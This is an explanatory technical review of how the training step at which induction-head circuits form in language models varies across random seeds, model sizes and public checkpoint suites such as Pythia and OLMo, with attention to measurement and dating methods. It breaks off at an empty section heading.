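# How the timing of in-context learning circuits varies across random seeds and model sizes

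## What forms during training, and what a seed changes

In-context learning is a language model's use of information in its prompt to improve its predictions without changing its weights. Some of this ability comes from a small circuit of attention heads that lets the model continue a sequence that has already appeared in its context. The circuit forms during pretraining, usually early and within a fairly short stretch. The step at which it forms can differ between runs that differ only in random seed, and between small and large models.

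A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass a vector for each token position through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. These comparisons produce attention weights that sum to one, and the head adds information from each of those positions to the current one in proportion to its weight. Pretraining starts with random model weights and proceeds in steps. Each step takes a batch of text, measures the loss (how improbable the model made the tokens that came next), computes the gradient of that loss, and adjusts the model weights slightly in the direction that reduces it.

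### The induction circuit

Suppose a text contains the token A followed by B, and A appears again later (A B … A). If the text is repeating itself, the next token is B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers produce this prediction.

First, a previous-token head at B's position attends one place back, to A, and copies A's identity into B's vector. That vector now encodes both B and the token before it. In a later layer, an induction head at the second A uses a query that encodes the current token and keys computed from the previous-token information stored at each position. B's position matches best because B came after an A. The induction head attends there and copies B's identity, which raises B's logit, the raw score from which the model computes B's probability.

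The circuit needs two layers because a single head computes its attention only from the vector it attends from and the vector it attends to. Without an earlier head's work, B's vector contains nothing about A. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head has a trainable number that sets how much each position's key is blended with the key one place earlier, so the head gets the previous-token information without needing an earlier layer. One-layer models, which otherwise never develop much in-context learning, then did develop it, and two-layer models developed it sooner than they did without the change. This is stronger evidence than switching off a head in a finished model, which, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, shows only that the model relies on the head at that checkpoint. The earlier start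 in two-layer models also suggests that part of the normal delay is the time the model takes to form the previous-token step.

Real heads do not match the diagram exactly. In a comment printed with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, replaced the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions. For the previous-token head, exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the head. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered only about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered a further 10%. There are also signs that GPT-2 produces the same behaviour in another way, in which the earlier head passes on the position of the previous A and the later head attends to the position after it.

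Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases cannot help. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying).

### Attention, output and success at copying

A researcher can estimate when the circuit forms by tracking a head's attention, the head's effect on the output, or the whole model's behaviour. These can change at different times.

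The usual measure of attention is the prefix-matching score. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, take a random sequence x, repeat it once, and compute for head h in layer l

$$\text{PS} = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=|x|+1}^{2|x|} \alpha^{(h,l)}\left(x_i,\; x_{i-(|x|-1)}\right)$$

where |x| is the length of the sequence and α is the attention weight from the first token in the brackets to the second. The sum runs over the second copy. If x is A B C, the doubled sequence is A B C A B C, and the fourth position (the second A) should attend to position 4 − 2 = 2, which holds B. A score of 1 means that all the attention lands in the right place. A middling score needs a baseline, since a head with few tokens to choose from will often hit the right one by luck. In simulations of random attention, Aoyama and colleagues found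 that a model with a context of four tokens needs a score of 0.72 to stand out from chance at the 1% level. With sixteen tokens the bar falls to 0.16.

A head can attend to the right token without copying it. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores, meaning that they attend to the expected token but lower its logit. Logit attribution measures copying by passing the head's output directly through the model's final output matrix and calculating what share of the resulting boost goes to the correct token. It does not capture the head's effects through later layers.

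Copying accuracy measures the whole model's performance as the share of predictions on the same doubled sequence in which the correct token ranks first. Aoyama and colleagues found that this accuracy rises slightly later than the head-level scores. The delay is partly due to the measure itself, because accuracy doesn't change when a correct token rises from 50,257th place to second. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a single prompt instead of an average, and record when the token that continues the pattern first becomes the most probable one. Even within one run, measures like these date a later event than attention scores do.

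### Reading a time off a curve

Emergence time is the training step or token count at which a specified measure first passes a set threshold. Researchers choose the threshold in three main ways.

The simplest is a threshold: the first checkpoint at which the score exceeds, say, 0.3. Another is the steepest slope, the point where the curve climbs fastest. Aoyama and colleagues credit this approach to Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, who were dating the appearance of grammar-tracking heads in BERT, an older type of language model. The formula in that paper picks out something slightly different, though:

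$$\text{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t\; [f(t+\Delta)-f(t)] - [f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]$$

This is the point of greatest acceleration, where the slope over the next Δ steps most exceeds the slope over the last Δ steps. On an S-shaped curve, acceleration peaks near the start of the rise and slope peaks about halfway up, so the two readings can differ by a substantial part of the transition. The third method, which Aoyama and colleagues use, fits three straight segments to the curve (flat, rising, flat) and takes the first knot, where the first flat segment meets the rising one.

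The choice of dating method affects how much the timing appears to vary between seeds. Two runs might both begin to climb at step 1,000, with one gaining 0.1 in score every 100 steps and the other every 300. A threshold of 0.3 would date them at steps 1,300 and 1,900, while the first knot would date both at 1,000. Because a threshold date depends on both when the transition starts and how fast it proceeds, two studies of the same checkpoints could report very different variation between seeds without either being wrong.

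### The public model suites and their clocks

Much of the evidence comes from models whose developers released weights from many points in training. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, consists of ten models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a collection of English documents containing about 300 billion tokens. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, for ten runs per size. OLMo is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with open weights, data and training recipe. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts version, in which each token passes through only some of the network's feed-forward blocks.

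The spacing of a released run's checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can date an event in training. Pythia has checkpoints at step 0, at powers of two up to 512, and then at every thousandth step to 143,000. Baherwani and colleagues date an ability to the midpoint between the last checkpoint without it and the first one with it, so seeds that acquire it at steps 1,100 and 1,900 would both be dated to step 1,500. The original OLMo allows even less precision, because its first checkpoint after initialisation comes at about 4 billion tokens, and Aoyama and colleagues judge that the circuit has probably formed by then.

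Training time can be measured in steps or in tokens. The number of tokens processed equals steps × sequences per batch × tokens per sequence. Every Pythia model uses batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens per step, so steps and tokens give the same ordering within that suite, but they may give different orderings between suites. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, so the circuit needs fewer steps to form, but each step uses more text. In Aoyama and colleagues' fit, doubling the batch size brings emergence forward by about 23% in steps but delays it by about 55% in tokens. A claim that one model forms the circuit "earlier" than another is therefore ambiguous unless it gives the unit or the two models share a batch size and context length.

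### What a seed fixes

A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and it determines the random choices in a training run. These are mainly the initial weights and the order of the training data. Some training recipes also use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step, and the seed determines which parts.

In Pythia, a new seed changes the contents of the training sequences as well as their order. The training code shuffles whole documents and then packs them end to end into sequences of fixed length, so the seed affects which documents sit next to each other and where the cuts fall. For this reason, van der Wal and colleagues speak of "batch composition". When runs differ in both their initial weights and their data, comparing them cannot show which of the two changed the emergence time. Olsson and colleagues gave every model on a given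 dataset the same examples in the same order. Differences in data order therefore do not affect their comparison of model sizes, but because they trained each model only once, they could not estimate how much the seed matters.

The seed also affects which heads become induction heads. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), three baseline runs produced twelve induction heads in total, out of 144 possible sites, and no two runs had a site in common. Tracking one numbered head across seeds would therefore be useless, and timing studies instead track the highest score over all heads or the number of heads above a threshold.

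Two training runs with the same seed can still differ because of rounding. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in the last digits, and a graphics processor may add up a long sum in an order that depends on the hardware. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that changing the number of processors can also change the order of the batches, and that different makes of chip draw different random numbers from the same seed. They removed these sources of variation for one model of about 1.6 billion parameters, so that anyone can replay a training step exactly on other hardware. Ordinary releases, including Pythia and OLMo, do not guarantee this.

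Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that extremely small perturbations early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity fades quickly as training goes on. Induction heads form early, so they may form during the sensitive period. However, the study measured divergence by loss barriers, similarity of representations and distance between weights, and two runs could differ greatly on all of these but still form induction heads at the same step.

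### Training as a deterministic flow

Theorists often replace training with an idealisation called gradient flow. It is the limit of gradient descent as the steps become smaller and more numerous, with each gradient computed in exact arithmetic on the whole data distribution instead of one batch. The weights then follow a smooth path that always descends the average loss in the steepest direction. Nothing along this path is random, so two runs of the same architecture that start from the same weights follow the same path and form the circuit at the same moment.

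In this picture, a seed changes only the starting weights, because there are no batches to order or pack and there is no rounding. Different starting weights could still produce a wide spread in emergence times, since a deterministic path can depend sharply on where it begins. For example, the flow slows sharply near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but some direction still lowers the loss, and a slightly different start can make the delay there much longer or shorter. A larger model also descends a different loss surface, so its typical emergence time could differ from a small model's even without randomness.

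Actual training adds gradient noise, the difference between the gradient on one batch and the gradient on the whole distribution. If gradient flow explains timing well, the spread between seeds should come almost entirely from the initial weights, so runs that share those weights should form the circuit at nearly the same time whatever the order of their data. If the timing of these runs varies nearly as much as that of runs with different initial weights, gradient flow leaves out the main cause of the spread.

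## Public checkpoints: timing across model sizes

The first studies of saved checkpoints suggested that models of very different sizes form the induction circuit after training on about the same number of tokens. Nearly all the evidence comes from a single run at each size, and many of the checkpoints are far apart in the part of training where the circuit forms.

### A common window of a few billion tokens

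Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of its context than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. Induction heads formed over the same period, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. The advantage then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training, both in two-layer models and in a model with 13 billion parameters.

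For the larger models, that window is roughly one gap between saved checkpoints, about as narrow as the data allowed. Anthropic had saved its six "full-scale" models, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, only at steps that were powers of two. Step 2,048 falls at 2.15 billion tokens, and in the four smallest models step 4,096 falls at about 4.3 billion. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that with about 15 points in time, it is less surprising that two changes seem to coincide.

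Their small models, with one to six layers, show the timing more precisely because the researchers saved them every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens. In these models, the change came at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. But they all have the same width and the same number of heads per layer, so comparing them tests the effect of depth more than of size in general. They also shared a learning rate schedule, with the rate rising over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which could make the change happen at similar times regardless of model size.

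In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to Pythia and to other kinds of head. They analysed models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters across 154 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest set of connections that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance on a task, then added up how strongly the heads in that set behaved like a given kind of head, such as induction heads. In most of the models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens of training. Successor heads, which make the model more likely to predict the next item in a series ("Friday" after "Thursday"), emerged at about the same time. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name ("Mary") to the end of a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", appeared between 2 and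 8 billion tokens.

This method shows when a circuit is in place more reliably than when it starts to form. Tigges and colleagues note that the circuits found at early checkpoints, where the model still does the task badly, are generally not meaningful, so each curve is least reliable at its start. They also rescaled each model's curve across its checkpoints, which hides differences in absolute strength between model sizes.

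Tigges and colleagues tested behaviour in models of up to 12 billion parameters. On the John-and-Mary task, models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models learned at about the pace of the 160-million one. Each size had only one run, so the two largest models may have learned more slowly because of their size or because of their random seeds. Tigges and colleagues suggest that timing is broadly similar across sizes because models learn skills in order of how often the training data requires them, and all Pythia models train on the same data. This is plausible, but the models also share an architecture and training setup, so comparing them can't isolate the influence of the data.

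### Earlier and later heads within Pythia

Li (2026) examined 22 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and 410M in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*. Neither model showed any previous-token or induction behaviour up to about 0.5 billion tokens. The circuit then formed between 1 and 4 billion tokens, starting with the previous-token step. In both models, the previous-token score was 0.37 at step 512 and 0.95 at step 1,000. Induction attention, better prediction of repeated random sequences, and the connections between previous-token and induction heads followed within the same window.

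This is the closest agreement between sizes in any of these studies. A score measured partway through its rise gives more information about timing than a checkpoint that only shows whether the head is present. If the two curves have similar shapes, the shared score of 0.37 at step 512 implies that the models' timing differs by much less than the gap between checkpoints. However, the larger model is only 2.6 times the size of the smaller one, and Li had one run of each.

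Li also tested whether the future previous-token head stood out before it formed, by measuring how much of the position-dependent part of the head's query and key weights distinguishes tokens before the current one from tokens after it. At step 512, the future head ranked at the 3rd or 4th percentile in its model on this measure. By step 1,000 it was in the top tenth. Li had registered the question before downloading any checkpoint, and reports a clear negative result. This result is compatible with gradient flow, because the starting weights could decide which head wins through a property that no one has thought to measure.

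In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared when induction heads and function-vector heads, which both support learning from a prompt, appear during training. A function-vector head compactly encodes the task that the prompt's examples demonstrate. To find these heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. In seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 (about 2.1 billion tokens) and function-vector heads at around step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens).

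The study used only eight checkpoints per model, so both dates are rough. Their order is much more certain, because a sixteenfold difference is far larger than any plausible rounding error. Comparing model sizes is also harder because Yin and Steinhardt averaged the top 2% of heads, which is about one head in the 70M model and about twenty in the 6.9B model. A single early head would immediately raise the average in the small model but barely change it in the large one.

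Which of the two dates marks the start of in-context learning depends on the measure. Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on tasks taught by ten examples. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads reduced accuracy little more than disabling random heads did, whereas disabling function-vector heads reduced it far more. Olsson and colleagues' measure is how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th, and on it induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. The common window at a few billion tokens therefore applies to copying and to this token-based measure. Accuracy on tasks taught by examples began to improve at about the same time but kept rising slowly long afterwards.

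### Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE

The Pythia models all share one training recipe. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) compared models of similar size trained with different recipes: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B (0724 release), and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion per token. Xu sampled roughly ten checkpoints per model, spaced more widely as training went on.

The study uses a selectivity screen to identify heads. Each of 2,000 test sequences has 256 tokens, contains a random pair A B somewhere in the filler, and ends with a second A. For every head, Xu divides the attention from the final A to B by a baseline for the other positions, and classifies the head as an induction head if the ratio is at least 50. If the baseline is the average over the other 255 positions, a ratio of 50 corresponds to only about 16% of the head's attention, which is fairly low compared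 with a prefix-matching threshold of 0.3. The screen scores previous-token heads the same way.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three induction heads by | 6 billion tokens | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| The same point in steps | 3,000 | 11,000 | 5,000 |
| Preceding checkpoint in the sample | 1.1 billion tokens | 10 billion | none |
| Five induction heads by | 6 billion tokens | never | 20 billion |
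| Thirty previous-token heads by | 6 billion tokens | 117 billion | 20 billion |

Much of the difference in the top row, where Pythia appears to form its circuit three or four times sooner than the other two, comes from the choice of checkpoints. Xu sampled Pythia at step 512 and next at step 3,000, skipping the public checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000. In a separate test of the screen's noise level, Xu measured step 1,000 and found a head with a ratio of 125, so at least one induction head had formed by 2.1 billion tokens. The earliest OLMoE checkpoint Xu could obtain, at 20 billion tokens, already had the circuit, which could have formed at any point before then.

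The difference between Pythia and OLMo is harder to explain away. Pythia had three qualifying heads by 6 billion tokens, while OLMo still had fewer than three at 10 billion. But the number of heads may be a poor measure of timing for a model that never has many. OLMo's final circuit contains just three induction heads, so reaching three nearly amounts to completing the circuit, whereas Pythia had at least five by 6 billion tokens. It is also unclear when OLMo's first head appeared, because Xu's figures conflict. One table shows a head of the final circuit already passing the screen at 2 billion tokens, but the later analysis of how membership changes puts the first head at about 10 billion.

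OLMo reaches thirty previous-token heads long after its induction heads form. This is still consistent with the two-step mechanism, because an induction head needs only one previous-token head. The thirty-head milestone marks when a common attention pattern spread through the model.

OLMoE reached three heads before OLMo in training steps, but the order in tokens is unclear. OLMoE had three heads by step 5,000, and OLMo reached three later. Pythia and OLMo process about 2.1 million tokens per step, and OLMoE processes about twice that. OLMoE therefore reached three heads at some point in its first 20 billion tokens, while OLMo did so between 10 and 23 billion. Xu also stresses that each model is a single run. Pythia and OLMo differ in architecture and data as well as in seed, so the gap between them can't be attributed to any one of these.

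### Heads that enter and leave the circuit

The heads that first perform induction are often not the ones that perform it at the end of training. Xu compared the heads that passed the screen when the circuit first appeared with those that passed at the final checkpoint, dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. The overlap was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu moved the threshold from 30 to 100, so heads near the cut-off do not explain the low overlap.

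The ratios of OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1, while another head's rose from 25 to 165. In OLMo, some heads became induction heads late, but all the early ones remained so. Tigges and colleagues had already seen similar exchanges among other kinds of head. In Pythia 160M, one head began acting as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, while the model's performance on the task held steady.

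Xu then switched off the early heads that had lost their induction pattern, to test whether the model still relied on them. In Pythia, this lowered accuracy on the test sequences by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed, but had no effect at the end of training. By then the heads had become attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token and contribute little. In OLMoE, switching off the equivalent group still lowered accuracy by 4 points at the end, a large drop given that final accuracy was only about 4 to 5%. These heads were therefore still part of the mechanism, although the screen no longer detected them. The two strongest now attended to the earlier copy of the current token, which is probably a useful step towards finding the token that followed it.

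This affects how to date the circuit. One could identify the induction heads in a finished model and trace them back through training. The last of these heads passed Xu's threshold at 80 billion tokens in Pythia 1B and at 1,677 billion in OLMoE. Dating the circuit from when the whole set had passed would put the date one or two orders of magnitude later, even though the model had working induction heads long before. Using the highest score over all heads at each checkpoint avoids this problem, because a replacement head counts as much as the original.

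### Label copying and retrieval in OLMo 2

Two studies of OLMo 2, a later generation of the OLMo family, follow related abilities through much longer training runs. Neither measures when the basic induction circuit forms, and both start well after that has probably happened.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave models short lists of sentences with invented labels and asked for the label of a new sentence. Labels appeared twice in some lists and only once in others. The tests covered six checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model and five of the 7-billion one, with thirty prompts of each kind. Three abilities appeared in order:

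- **Copying a repeated label** was present at the first checkpoint of both models, at 21 billion tokens for the 1B and 42 billion for the 7B.
- **Withholding a label when none had repeated** emerged between 315 and 839 billion tokens in the 1B. The 7B already did it at 42 billion.
- **Choosing a label by the class of the sentence** was in place by 630 billion tokens in the 7B and never developed in the 1B.

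Size seems to matter a great deal for the last two. The larger model withheld labels after at most one-seventh as many training tokens, and only the larger model learned to match by class. These are single runs with few prompts, but the spacing between checkpoints is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. So even if basic copying emerges at the same time in small and large models, circuits that build on it may not. Gao and Gao also tested Pythia 1.4B, but it stayed at chance on the task at all six checkpoints, so it provides no timing estimate.

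Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, counted retrieval heads in the 7B model. These heads find a needed piece of text far back in the context. Bayram hid a random passcode in a long passage, asked the model for it at the end, and counted a head if its strongest attention fell on the passcode often enough. Over 45 checkpoints, from 84 to 3,859 billion training tokens, the count stayed near 100 until about 2,014 billion and then rose roughly 3.5-fold.

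The jump comes about a thousand times later than induction heads usually form, and Bayram does not claim that the two kinds of head are the same. The jump also may not mark a new circuit, because about a hundred such heads were present from the first checkpoint tested, and the count depends on the threshold and the length of the passage. The count also dropped briefly to 112 late in the run, and in the main analysis Bayram finds only 87 in the finished model. The result is better evidence that long-range attention kept changing than that retrieval first appeared at 2 trillion tokens.

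### What the checkpoint grids can resolve

The spacing of checkpoints puts a number on how much these dates can tell. Suppose a circuit is absent at a checkpoint with a tokens and present at the next one, with b tokens. If the true time is equally likely to lie anywhere in between on a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation in log time is

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(b/a)}{\sqrt{12}}$$

because a quantity spread evenly over an interval of width w has variance w²/12. When b is twice a, this gives 0.693/3.464 = 0.20, or about 20%. Spreading the time evenly over tokens instead of their logarithm gives nearly the same figure.

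| Checkpoints around the onset | Tokens (billions) | Spread from rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, steps 512 and 1,000 | 1.1 to 2.1 | 0.19 |
| Pythia, steps 1,000 and 2,000 | 2.1 to 4.2 | 0.20 |
| Pythia, steps 2,000 and 3,000 | 4.2 to 6.3 | 0.12 |
| Pythia 1B in the sparser sample, steps 512 and 3,000 | 1.1 to 6.3 | 0.51 |
| OLMo 1B, steps 5,000 and 11,000 | 10 to 23 | 0.23 |
| OLMoE, before step 5,000 | up to 20 | no lower limit |
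| Anthropic's small models, every 50 steps | near 2 | 0.007 |

Relative to the training step, Pythia's checkpoints are most widely spaced almost exactly where induction heads form. Models that appear to form them at the same step can therefore differ in timing by nearly a factor of two. The spacing can also exaggerate a small difference. If a researcher dates the circuit by the first checkpoint that contains it, models that formed it at steps 990 and 1,010 would be dated to steps 1,000 and 2,000.

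In the later releases, as in the original OLMo, some or all of the transition may be over before the first saved checkpoint. That checkpoint comes at 2 billion tokens for the 0724 release of OLMo 1B, and the earliest one that Xu found for OLMoE is at 20 billion. A first checkpoint saved after the transition gives only an upper limit on when the transition happened, and later checkpoints cannot supply a lower limit.

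### How strong a claim "the same time at every size" can be

Yin and Steinhardt's seven Pythia models span a factor of about 100 in parameters, and their induction heads all appear near step 1,000. This rules out a strong dependence of emergence time on the number of parameters, N. If the time grew or shrank as the square root of N, it would differ tenfold between the smallest and largest models, which even a coarse grid of checkpoints would reveal. A weaker dependence, such as N^0.15 or N^-0.15, could go undetected because the time would differ only twofold across the whole range, and that difference could fall between checkpoints. With those exponents, a tenfold larger model would form its induction heads about 40% later or 30% sooner, respectively.

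The agreement also provides some evidence about seeds, because models of different sizes necessarily start from different weights. If the choice of starting weights alone routinely changed the timing by a factor of five or ten, seven single runs would be unlikely to agree so closely, unless the effects of size and seed happened to cancel. A spread of 20 or 30% between seeds would easily fit these results.

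The claim that timing does not depend on model size holds best for the appearance of induction attention patterns within one model family that shares a batch size and training schedule. A regression on models trained for the purpose also finds no effect of size on when these patterns appear, although larger Pythia models succeed at copying earlier. A deterministic account of training therefore has to explain why the timing of induction attention depends so weakly on size, but single runs on these checkpoint grids cannot establish that it does not depend on size at all.

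## Ten Pythia seeds: when attention patterns appear

PolyPythias makes it possible to compare models of the same size and recipe that differ only in random seed. Van der Wal and colleagues trained 45 new models, which with the five originals make ten runs each at 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Every run has the usual 154 checkpoints. Each new seed changes both the initial weights and the batch composition, so either could cause a difference in timing between two runs.

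Seed 0, the original run at each size, isn't always comparable with the other seeds. According to the release list from van der Wal and colleagues, the 14M and 31M originals were trained on a version of the Pile without duplicate documents. Pythia Paths, an unsigned online note, points out that published comparisons with seed 0 at these two sizes therefore vary both the training data and the seed.

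The release also includes six extra 160M runs, three meant to vary only the data order and three only the initial weights. Comparing the two groups could help separate the effects of data order and initial weights.

### Agreement between seeds near step 1,000

Van der Wal and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions and compared each run's answers with those of seed 0. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

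$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If every question has four options and the models use them equally often, these values correspond to the same answer on about 78% and 63% of questions.

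Other measures start to change near step 1,000 at every size. Accuracy rises above chance on the easier tasks. Small classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors begin to recover linguistic information, such as parts of speech and the names of people and places. The classifiers' scores follow almost the same course at every size, with an average correlation of 0.99. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that core semantic functions emerge at a consistent stage of training, regardless of model size or seed.

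Van der Wal and colleagues link this stage to induction heads only by its timing. Step 1,000 comes at about 2.1 billion tokens, close to the 2.5 billion at which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads begin to form. Van der Wal and colleagues did not measure induction heads in any of the fifty runs, and they leave the formation of circuits in each seed to future work.

The peak in agreement is weak evidence for a shared circuit. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect it is an artefact of all the models initially choosing the same wrong default answers. They tested no checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 3,000, so the timing of the peak is uncertain.

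A more detailed comparison found that seeds were most similar earlier in training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probability distributions of five seeds at each model size using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The runs grew more alike between steps 16 and 256, while they were learning how common each token is, then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use context. By this measure, seeds diverge while the induction circuit forms.

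Some seeds may form the circuit before others, which could explain why their predictions differ for a while. But timing can't explain why the smallest models never become much more alike again, because its effect should fade once every seed has the circuit. Fehlauer and colleagues also warn that learning-rate warm-up, the gradual increase in the size of training updates at the start of a run, may distort these early phases. Pythia's warm-up ends by around step 2,000, and sharing it could help align the seeds.

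Even models without attention heads can go through similar phases. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained six seeds each of a Pythia-style transformer and two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV, which process text without standard attention. All three first came to match the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, and then of longer sequences. From step 80 onwards, the probabilities that different models gave the test words correlated at 0.93 or higher, even across architectures. Similar behaviour at the same step is therefore poor evidence that the same kind of attention head has just formed.

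### Training maps and the two outlier runs

Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for phases in the weights. For each checkpoint, they calculated 14 statistics, such as the average size and the variance of the weights. They fitted a hidden Markov model, which treats these statistics as signs of an unobserved state and assigns each checkpoint to one of five states. The sequence of states is the run's training map.

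Most runs pass through the states in order and never go back. Seeds 3 and 4 at 410M are the exceptions, and they also had sudden spikes in training loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. Both entered the third state early, skipped the fourth, and later returned to an earlier state. Their maps departed from the normal path long before their accuracy fell. But the maps give little early warning, because predicting final accuracy reliably took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

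These two outlier runs are better evidence about training stability than about when the circuit forms. A run could form its induction heads at the normal time and become unstable later, and the study doesn't report when the heads formed in either run.

The maps do provide a measure of spread between seeds, but for a different event. Van der Wal and colleagues describe the first change of state as happening around step 1,000, although the averages they report are later:

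| Model size | Average step of first change | Spread between seeds (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 | 700 |
| 31M | 7,000 | 700 |
| 70M | 6,000 | 600 |
| 160M | 2,000 | 0 |
| 410M, without the outliers | 18,000 | 22,600 |

At the three smallest sizes, the spread across seeds in when runs change state is 10 to 14% of the average. At 160M, every run changes state at the same checkpoint. At 410M, the spread is larger than the average, which suggests that a few runs changed much later than the others. But these are changes in the weights of the whole network, and most happen after the induction circuit has normally formed. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that the early changes may happen too consistently across seeds to reveal any connection with circuits.

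### Previous-token heads in 36 runs

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, directly measured the first half of the induction circuit in nine seeds at each of four sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M). The study uses only the newly trained seeds, which avoids the problem with seed 0. For each head and each sentence from ten English stories, Trott averaged the head's attention from each token to the one just before it, leaving out the first token. A head that always attends one place back scores 1. Trott tracked the highest score over all heads in each model.

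This score began to rise around step 1,000 at all four model sizes. A single smooth curve fitted to all the runs, with the logarithm of the training step as its only input, accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.95). Based on this curve, Trott places the onset between steps 512 and 2,000.

The high R² is weak evidence about how closely the timing matches across seeds, because few of the checkpoints fall during the rise. Trott used 16 checkpoints, and the paper lists every checkpoint up to step 1,000, then 50,000, 100,000 and 143,000. The list includes step 1,000 twice, so it has only 15 distinct steps, and one entry may be a misprint. As printed, it has nothing between steps 1,000 and 50,000. Most of the measurements come well before the rise or long after it, when the runs would have similar scores even if their timing differed.

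The same problem affects Trott's comparison of individual runs, in which the curves of two same-size models with different seeds correlate at 0.99 on average. Suppose two runs have the same low score up to step 512 and the same high score from step 50,000 onward, but at step 1,000 the first has completed half of its rise and the second three-quarters. Their correlation over the 15 listed checkpoints would still be 0.99. In Li's measurements of Pythia 160M and 410M, the previous-token score rose from 0.37 to 0.95 between steps 512 and 1,000. At that speed, the second run would be about 200 steps ahead, a difference of roughly 20%.

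Trott also found that larger models had an earlier onset, a steeper rise and a higher peak. Trott dated the onset to the first checkpoint at which attention was rising faster than a threshold rate per unit of log step, averaged over a range of thresholds. In a regression on the logarithm of model size, the coefficient for onset was −0.18 (standard error 0.05). The size of the coefficient suggests that onset is also in logarithms to the same base, though the paper doesn't state this. If so, onset time is proportional to N^-0.18, where N is model size, and a model ten times larger would start about a third sooner. Single runs on Pythia's grid could easily miss an effect of this size.

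Some of this apparent head start may come from measuring timing with thresholds, because a steeper curve crosses a threshold sooner. Larger models may therefore form stronger previous-token heads, whether or not they also form them earlier.

Model size affected the course of the rise more than the seed did. Trott placed the runs on a two-dimensional map according to how similar their curves were, and the runs of each size formed a cluster. On average, each cluster's centre was 2.4 to 11.4 times as far from the other centres as from its own runs.

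*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) covers the rise at the smallest size better. Rivière and Trott followed nine seeds of Pythia 14M through all 154 checkpoints and measured attention from an ambiguous noun to the word that clarifies it, such as from "lamb" to "marinated". The clarifying word always came just before the noun, so a previous-token head would score highly. In the original 14M run, one of the two most important heads behaved much like a previous-token head. When Rivière and Trott inserted "sort of" between the two words, it mostly attended to "of".

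Across the nine seeds, the largest increases in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. In Li's 160M and 410M runs, the previous-token score was already near its maximum by step 1,000. The tests differ, but this comparison supports Trott's finding that small models form these heads somewhat later.

### Similar dates, different layers

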